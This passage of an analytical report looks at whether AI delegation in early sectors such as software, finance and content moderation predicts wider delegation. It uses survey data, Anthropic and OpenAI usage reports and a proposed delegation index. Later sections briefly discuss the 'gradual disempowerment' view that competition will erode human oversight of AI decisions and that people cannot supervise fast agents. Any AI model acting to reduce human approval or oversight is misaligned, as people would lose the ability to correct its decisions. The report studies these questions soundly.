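| Finance | About 48% | 63% | About 15 | About 30% |
| Professional services | About 48% | 62% | About 14 | About 30% |
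| Manufacturing | About 25% | About 40% | 14.5 | 58% |

Manufacturing grew almost twice as fast as the other two industries in relative terms, but all three rose by nearly the same number of points. The gap between manufacturing and finance was about 23 points at both the start and the end of the year.

Manufacturing may be on the same diffusion curve as finance, but at an earlier point. If manufacturing keeps growing at the same rate on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its workers would need about a year and a half to get from 40% to 63%, and would reach finance's 2025 level in spring 2027. This forecast assumes that manufacturing has the same ceiling as finance. Two years of data can't confirm that, and people who operate machines all day may have little use for a chatbot.

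Health care, a late sector for delegation, has been slightly ahead of the national average in AI use since the new question began. Kent Applied found that this lead shrank from 2.9 points in the 12 weeks to January 2026 to 1.8 points in the 12 weeks to early October.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Use among firms with up to four employees then rose from under 20% in the spring to 23.3%, Willison's average for the six surveys to early October. A forecaster who had looked only at the spring figures might have concluded that AI use among small firms would not rise further.

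The clearest published forecast of catching up concerns American states, and it needed revision within months. As Anthropic (2026) reported in January, states where people used Claude least in August 2025 had gained on the others by November. The company measured each state's use with an index, its share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population, and fitted the equation

ln(index now) = a + β × ln(index three months earlier) + error

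An index of 1 means a state uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. If β is 1, the gaps between states stay the same, and the further β is below 1, the faster they close. The estimate of β was about 0.77, so the gaps, measured in logarithms, would shrink by 23% a quarter and halve in about eight months. Anthropic concluded that use per person could be equal across the country in two to five years, about ten times as fast as earlier technologies spread. It warned, however, that three months of data left much uncertainty.

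After adding data from February 2026, Anthropic lengthened the estimate to five to nine years. Gaps between countries widened slightly over the same period.

Comparing two dates tends to exaggerate this kind of convergence, because a state whose use was unusually high by chance in the first sample will usually be lower in the second. The model also relied on the assumption that every state would end up at the same level. But the same January report attributed nearly two-thirds of the variation in AI use among states to how many of their workers have computing or mathematical jobs. Some of the gap may be permanent unless those differences disappear.

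More firms can adopt AI without each firm using it more. The UK's national statistics office, the ONS, found that the average depth of businesses' AI use had changed little since 2023. Responses to its newer questions also showed that extensive use was more common among businesses with fewer than ten employees (17%) than among those with at least 250 (9%). This complicates the idea that large firms lead, although many large firms were unsure how much they used AI.

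### The fall in large firms' AI use in 2025

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census figures titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over six surveys fell from about 14% in July to about 12% in August. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* drew a similar conclusion from the survey, but cited an analyst who doubted that the question captured AI used for marketing, customer service or administration.

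No general decline followed the fall among large firms, although one would be expected if large firms lead the rest. Under the new wording, the rate among large firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, and it also rose in every other size group.

The cause of the fall is still unclear. The bureau stopped asking the old question soon afterwards, so there is no way to tell whether that series recovered. The fall may be due to chance. Allen's figures imply that only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 replies to each survey came from firms of this size. In a simple random sample of 440, a rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two separate six-survey averages would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a fall of two points is near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce. But the chart showed seven size groups, and a fall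 this large is more likely to appear by chance in at least one of seven groups than in a single group chosen in advance.

Commentators also had evidence against a general decline. The share of all firms that planned to use AI was 13.7%, up from 9.2% at the end of 2024. Growth had slowed in most large industries in the spring, but not in finance, where it continued until the old series ended. Rates also fell in some groups of smaller firms, but by less than among the large firms. The Conference Board's more successful recession rule requires a decline to be large and widespread, and a forecaster applying the same standard to AI would probably have waited.

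Even a real fall would have supported a narrower conclusion than the one in the chart's title. The rate among large firms more than doubled within months of the change in wording, so the old question had probably missed most of the large firms that used AI. Some of those firms may have been using it less for making products and more in their offices.

### Did people hand over more work to Claude?

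Another false signal appeared that same summer, in the opposite direction, about how much work people leave to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, classifies each conversation as automated or augmented. In an automated conversation, the user gives Claude a task with little discussion, or only gives feedback until the result is right. In an augmented one, the user learns from Claude, develops something with it step by step, or asks it to check a piece of work.

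A person who asks for a finished letter still decides whether to send it, so automation in this sense isn't delegation. But a steady rise in automation would suggest that people were becoming more willing to leave work to AI. The table covers Claude's chat service. Its last column shows "directive" conversations, the automated ones with minimal back-and-forth.

| Sample | Automated | Augmented | Directive |
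|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

When automated conversations overtook augmented ones in August 2025, Appel and colleagues suggested that models had improved, that people had grown more confident in them, or that different people were now using Claude. By November, the automated share had fallen by four percentage points. Anthropic then wrote that the August spike had "overstated" the speed of the change. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because the November share was higher than the first one measured. It added that new features, such as memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude step by step.

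Part of the spike came from a change in method. Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with a newer Claude model than they had used for the previous report. When they reclassified them with the older model, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference could explain half of the rise since the winter, and it is as large as the entire later fall. The directive share rose substantially with either model, so the increase was at least partly real, but its size is uncertain.

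The augmented share of chat conversations, those in which people collaborated with Claude, edged up again to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. That was almost as high as a year earlier, even though the models had become much more capable.

Businesses that connect Claude to their own software automate far more. In August 2025, 77% of their use was automated. This share had fallen sharply by February 2026, though not necessarily because companies took work back. Claude Code made up much more of the traffic by then, and it splits a programming job into many small requests, each of which the index classifies separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows. Automation was spreading into new fields even as the overall automated share fell. The shares of automated sales work, including drafting emails to potential customers, and of automated work monitoring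 markets and proposing investments each at least doubled in three months.

The February data also contradicted Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users would automate more. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to develop their work with Claude step by step, and much less likely to hand over a complete task. Some of them may always have worked this way, and the data exclude people who stopped using Claude. Among programmers using Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new ones, so a forecast for one product based on early adopters of the other would have got the direction wrong.

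The June 2026 edition has no automated share comparable with earlier ones, because Anthropic changed how it samples conversations and which products it covers. It does include a rating of how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people left more decisions to Claude Code for the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code. The difference persisted when the products ran on the same model.

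People who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate. But if the product itself matters this much, late adopters could start leaving far more decisions to AI because their employer replaced a chatbot with an agent, and past trends in chatbot use would not have predicted that change.

### From OpenAI's engineers to other companies' lawyers

OpenAI's engineers moved from a chatbot, ChatGPT, to an agent, Codex, before its legal and recruiting staff did. Until August 2025, the average employee produced less than 10% of their AI output with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By January 2026, engineers had shifted more than half of their use to Codex, while the share for legal and recruiting staff was still close to zero. Johnston and colleagues found that these departments reached about 20% by early April and 75% within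 another month. By June, the average engineer produced 99% of their output with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85%.

Within this one company, the early group did predict the direction the late groups took. The late groups passed the halfway mark about four months after the engineers, and moved much faster once they had started.

Codex's share of output was much lower at OpenAI's customers than at OpenAI. In June 2026, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output in customer organisations, 15.2% of the average data worker's, and 1.9% of the average legal user's. These averages are low mainly because most people in these jobs did not use Codex at all. Codex produced 17.6% of all legal users' combined output, because the few who used it produced a lot. The occupations ranked in the same order as at OpenAI, but the Codex share for OpenAI's lawyers was more than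 80 percentage points higher than for customers' lawyers, and also far higher than for customers' engineers.

Johnston and colleagues see OpenAI as a preview partly because, they write, its staff used Codex in the second half of 2025 much as customers did in mid-2026, with engineers ahead and other departments behind. The engineers' share in customer organisations had grown fivefold since the start of the year. The number of people using Codex for non-programming work or personal purposes was growing faster than the number of developers. They also argue that firms can try out new ways of working more cheaply with software than factories could with electric motors.

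OpenAI's late departments took four to ten months to go from where they were in the second half of 2025 to using mostly Codex. If customers kept to the same timetable, the average legal user would reach that point between October 2026 and April 2027. That would be a very large change from a starting point of 1.9%.

There are good reasons to expect customers to take longer. Besides having unlimited use and knowing the models well, OpenAI's staff had training sessions and a company-wide push to adopt Codex around the time of the jump in April. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge this and describe OpenAI as unrepresentative. OpenAI goes further in its own summary, concluding that the pattern is "likely to be what the future of work looks like". The company sells Codex, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

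It is also unclear why the late departments followed. Lawyers may have imitated engineers, or they may have waited until Codex suited their work. Codex began as a tool that programmers controlled by typing commands, and later gained desktop apps and features for other office work. If the lawyers were waiting for these changes, better software could bring other companies' lawyers to Codex without engineers' example, but a training drive at OpenAI would not affect them.

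The quick spread of AI between departments of one company is weak evidence that it will spread quickly between industries. OpenAI's lawyers and engineers share managers, security rules and software, while a law firm has its own clients, confidentiality duties and insurers, and no engineers working alongside its lawyers. The gap between OpenAI's lawyers and lawyers elsewhere suggests that the workplace matters at least as much as the profession.

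The percentages also describe people's use of AI, not their work as a whole. A lawyer who spends one hour a week with AI, all of it in Codex, scores 100%. The number of agents people run at once is better evidence of delegation, because somebody running five can hardly approve every step each one takes. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents working at once at some point. About two-thirds of users at its customers never ran more than one at a time.

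Anthropic's staff have run into the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company "could be a leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. Anthropic's experience adds less support to OpenAI's case than a second example normally would, because Anthropic has the same advantages as OpenAI, and both could be poor guides to how a hospital or an insurer will use AI.

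Other companies may have to reorganise before they can follow OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often required these companies to reorganise jobs and workplaces around AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have gone a long way towards doing. A law firm can buy the same agent in an afternoon, but it will need longer to decide who checks the agent's work.

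## How could a forecaster use early-sector data to estimate society-wide delegation?

A forecaster can combine figures on AI use and delegation into an index that estimates the share of an economy's decisions that AI systems make without a person's approval. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to choose the weights and to find data on sectors that have barely started to delegate.

### An index and how it can mislead

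For each sector, the forecaster multiplies three numbers, then adds up the results:

index = sum of (w × u × a) over all sectors

Here w is the sector's weight in the economy, u is the share of its decisions that AI assists, and a is the share of those AI-assisted decisions that take effect without approval. The weights add up to 100%.

The table shows an invented economy with one early sector.

| | Weight | AI use | Unapproved share | Contribution to the index |
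|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sector | 5% | 60% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Rest of the economy | 95% | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | | 1.6% |

AI makes about 1.6% of this economy's decisions alone, and three-quarters of those are in the early sector. If the early sector's unapproved share doubles to 80%, the index rises to about 2.8%, even though nothing changes in the other 95% of the economy. The index would also reach 2.8% if the early sector stayed the same and the unapproved share elsewhere rose from 2% to about 8%. Only the second change would bring society-wide delegation closer.

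The forecaster should therefore report the rest of the economy separately. Outside the early sector, AI makes 0.4% of decisions alone at the start. That share stays the same if only the early sector changes, but rises to about 1.7% if delegation spreads. When there are many sectors, counting those in which AI makes at least, say, 10% of decisions alone also helps, because this count is closer to the meaning of society-wide delegation than the total is.

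The forecaster needs the share of decisions that use AI, but most published rates give the share of firms that use it. If 40% of hospitals use AI, and they use it for a tenth of their decisions, the correct rate is about 4%. Using 40% instead would make the hospitals' contribution to the estimate ten times too large.

The closest regular measure of delegation is the share of work hours in which people use generative AI, which Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate every quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. It reflects how much people use AI as well as how many do. But it leaves out systems that run without a person, such as a fraud filter that blocks payments overnight, so the forecaster would have to add these from other records. Otherwise, when a firm moves from using AI for advice to delegating decisions fully, its assisted hours could fall even as AI makes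 more of its decisions.

### Choosing the weights

A forecaster can weight sectors by jobs, output, the number of decisions or the stakes (how much people could lose if the decisions are wrong). The next table keeps the rates from the invented economy and changes only the early sector's weight.

| Weights based on | Early sector's weight | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5% | 1.6% |
| Output | 10% | 2.8% |
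| Number of decisions | 50% | 12.2% |
| Stakes | 1% | 0.6% |

Weighting by output instead of jobs raises the index as much as doubling the early sector's unapproved share did. Real figures are also sensitive to weights, as the employment-weighted rate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* showed. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), the economist John Haltiwanger noted that an estimate of nearly 80%, which was weighted by employment, had contributed to a sense that AI was arriving very fast.

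Jobs and output are easy to find in official statistics, but neither has much to do with how many decisions a sector makes. Counting decisions is worse, because advertising software makes so many tiny choices that it could dominate the index even if AI made no decisions about loans, medical treatment or prison sentences.

Weighting decisions by their stakes comes closest to measuring what most people want to know. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that measures of adoption distinguish high-consequence uses from low-consequence ones, and uses that replace people from those that assist them. The two groups disagree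 about where AI is heading, but an index that weights decisions by their stakes would be useful to both.

Such an index has to weight decisions by their stakes within each sector as well as between sectors. A bank might delegate 40% of its AI-assisted decisions but only 2% of the money at risk, because it delegates card checks and keeps people in charge of large loans. The index should then record the bank's unapproved share as 2%. Someone also has to assign a monetary value to harms such as a wrongly refused visa, and reasonable people will choose different values.

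As a practical compromise, the forecaster could weight the main index by jobs and publish a second version weighted by stakes for decisions with a recorded value, such as loans, payments and insurance claims. The forecaster should also keep the weights fixed for several years. Otherwise the index would rise whenever software companies hired more people, even if no organisation delegated anything new.

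### A fair test of the early sectors

The index describes the present. To test whether early sectors are a leading indicator for the rest of society, the forecaster needs to compare forecasts made with and without the early sectors' data.

Before looking at the results, the forecaster should write down which sectors count as early, which count as late, and how long the lag between them should be. Someone who tries ten early sectors with five lags tests 50 combinations. If each has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, two or three probably will.

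The forecaster next predicts each late sector's figure from its own past, then repeats the forecast with the early sector's figure from, say, six months earlier added, and compares the two forecasts' errors on later data. In this invented example, the late sector's unapproved share rises over four quarters.

| Quarter | Actual share | Forecast from own past | Forecast with early sector added |
|---|---|---|---|
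| 1 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Adding early-sector data to the forecast reduces the average squared error by a third, from about 0.11 to 0.075. But the whole improvement comes from the third quarter. Over the other three quarters, the forecast that uses early-sector data has almost three times the error of the one that doesn't. Four quarters are far too few to establish whether the data improves the forecast.

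Testing many late sectors together gives the forecaster more data, but 20 sectors over four quarters do not amount to 80 independent tests, because a new AI model may affect all the sectors in the same month. To account for such shared causes, the forecaster can run the test again with the national average in place of the early sector. If the average predicts late sectors just as well, the early sector has no special predictive value. The early sector should also predict late sectors better than firms' own plans for AI use over the next six months, which the Census Bureau already collects.

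### Which series are long enough

No data series on delegation is long enough for this test, and the series on AI use are only just becoming useful. The last column of the table counts separate six-month periods because a forecaster using a six-month lag gets only one new test from each period.

| Series | What it measures | Period | Complete six-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, old wording | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2023 to November 2025 | Four |
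| Census survey, new wording | Firms using AI in any function | November 2025 to October 2026 | One |
| Generative AI tracker | Work hours assisted | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | Three |
| Bank of England surveys | Autonomy of AI in UK finance | 2024 and 2026 | None, because the questions differ |

The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, so the old series has dozens of observations, but many of them reflect nearly the same conditions. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts the data, keeps separate series for the two wordings of the survey question. The bureau's change to the question in October 2026 may require a third series.

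The generative AI tracker measures intensity in the right unit, but it has few observations and its estimates are noisy. Bick and colleagues estimate that generative AI assisted 3.2% of work hours among workers in life, physical and social science in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% two quarters later and 10.1% in the quarter after that. Scientists may have changed their habits that quickly, but a small sample is at least as likely to explain the swings.

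Poleg averages the data for the tracker's 20 industries over three quarters at a time, because sampling alone makes single quarters fluctuate. Averaging makes the ranking of industries more reliable but the timing of changes less precise. Seven quarters produce only five overlapping averages, so a forecaster could easily miss an early sector's lead of three or six months.

Since 2023, the European Union's database of moderation decisions has recorded whether platforms made each decision automatically. It is the best long record of delegation, but it covers only content moderation, a sector that adopted AI early. No hospital, school or law firm publishes anything comparable, so a forecaster has data on a possible predictor but no data on later sectors to test it against.

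### Approvals, reversals and appeals

To fill this gap, organisations would have to report four numbers for each kind of decision: how many were made with AI assistance, how many took effect without human approval, how many were later reversed by people, and how many were appealed by those affected. It would also be useful to report how long each approval took, because a very short time, such as two seconds for a loan, would show that the clerk had not read the application.

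AI companies can supply only part of this data. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests from a customer's software into sessions, so it can count an agent's actions but not its finished decisions. It does have session data for its own staff, who went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Similar data over time from hospitals or insurers would help a forecaster more than another survey of who uses AI.

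Data on reversals and appeals also need careful collection. Suppose two insurers each let AI settle 10,000 claims and each reverse 20 of them. The first insurer found its 20 errors by checking 1,000 claims at random, so it can estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 were wrong. The second checked only when customers complained, so it might have 20 errors or 2,000. Both would report a reversal rate of 0.2%, so a forecaster would also need to know how many claims each insurer checked and how it chose them.

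Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Collecting these numbers would make the wait less harmful. A quarterly survey starting in January 2027 would have 16 observations by the end of 2030, enough for a rough test with a six-month lag.

### Slow spread where errors are costly

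Forecasters who disagree about delegation already expect different results from early-sector data. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that it will spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

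They think safety is a major reason for this delay. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from what doctors already knew, which didn't help find new cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so developers must learn from experience separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation. If so, delegation in software companies is weak evidence about hospitals. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that firms must build products, change how they work and deal with regulation before a new ability affects the economy.

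### Competition that pushes everyone to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome such delays. Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers, a firm that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind its rivals and may not survive. Investors will favor firms that can copy an AI system cheaply over firms that must train people for years. Employers and workers will have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which will make it harder to return to human decisions later.

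They think governments will face similar pressure from rival states and the cost of employing officials. Laws requiring human oversight would help mostly as stopgaps, because the more such a law costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it.

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, so slow delegation in the next few years would not refute their argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If error rates stopped falling, competition might push firms to delegate low-stakes decisions but never high-stakes ones.

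Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kulveit and colleagues, think that requiring a person to approve every action rarely lasts, because the person starts approving without thinking or a less careful competitor wins. A rising index would therefore fit both accounts. The two groups disagree about what replaces approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what a system can access, and they predict that more and more jobs will consist of such work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely supervise work that is so fast, large and complex.

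They also disagree about whether carelessness is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be profitable, and cite driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. This is a good example, but it involves a handful of companies in an industry where crashes make the news and regulators can take cars off the road. An insurer that wrongly refuses claims may profit from its mistakes for years before anyone notices.

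### What surveyed experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, regularly asks a panel of experts for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 339 experts from the first surveys. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The researchers had shown the experts an older starting estimate of 2%, so the forecasts might have been higher if the experts had seen the 4% figure. The panel also expected 8% in 2027, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, so forecasters can check its predictions before 2030.

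The forecast is based on work hours, which measure AI use, so it barely narrows the range of possible delegation rates. If AI assisted with 18% of decisions and 2% of those took effect without approval, AI would make about 0.4% of all decisions alone. If 40% of those took effect without approval, it would make about 7%.

The panel's forecast for driverless taxis does concern delegation. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the panel's superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, expected 8%. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so it would have to double about once a year to reach 20% by the end of 2030. At a constant growth rate, it would be about 5% at the end of 2028.

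These experts may have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Experts in the same survey expected AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

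Faster progress in AI's abilities does not necessarily bring faster delegation, and economists seem to expect delegation to lag well behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that AI would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but they expected economic growth and employment to stay close to trend. Some cited the slow and uneven spread of earlier technologies, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

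Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* likewise expect US employment to be only 0.5% lower by 2030, but 4% lower by 2035. One of them suggests watching the heaviest users of AI, because they may put competitive pressure on the rest. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument.

### What each side should see by 2030

Neither *AI as Normal Technology* nor *Gradual Disempowerment* gives figures for early sectors. The table turns their arguments into rough predictions for the end of 2030, with illustrative percentages. The finance row starts from the October 2026 UK survey, in which no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to trade, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

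| Early-sector data | If delegation spreads slowly where errors are costly | If competition pushes everyone to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by coding agents | Mostly without approval | Mostly without approval |
| UK financial firms whose agents make those costlier decisions alone | Under 20% | Over 50%, or rising quickly |
| Firms that keep human approval for costly decisions | Do about as well as their rivals | Lose business to their rivals |
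| Staff time spent on supervising AI | Rises | Falls relative to the work AI does |
| Value of early-sector data in forecasts of late sectors | Small where errors are costly | Large, especially where firms compete |

Most of the current data fall in the row on coding agents, which cannot help us decide between the two views. High-stakes decisions in finance would be more informative, because banks compete hard, have the necessary technology and can lose a lot of money from one mistake. If most banks delegated these decisions to AI by 2030 without harm, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow spread would look wrong for at least one important sector. If banks that kept human approval were just as profitable as the rest, Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain why competition had not put them at a disadvantage.

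The table omits reversal rates because a fall in reversals could mean either that AI systems are making fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them. Only random checks of decisions that nobody has complained about could distinguish between the two explanations.
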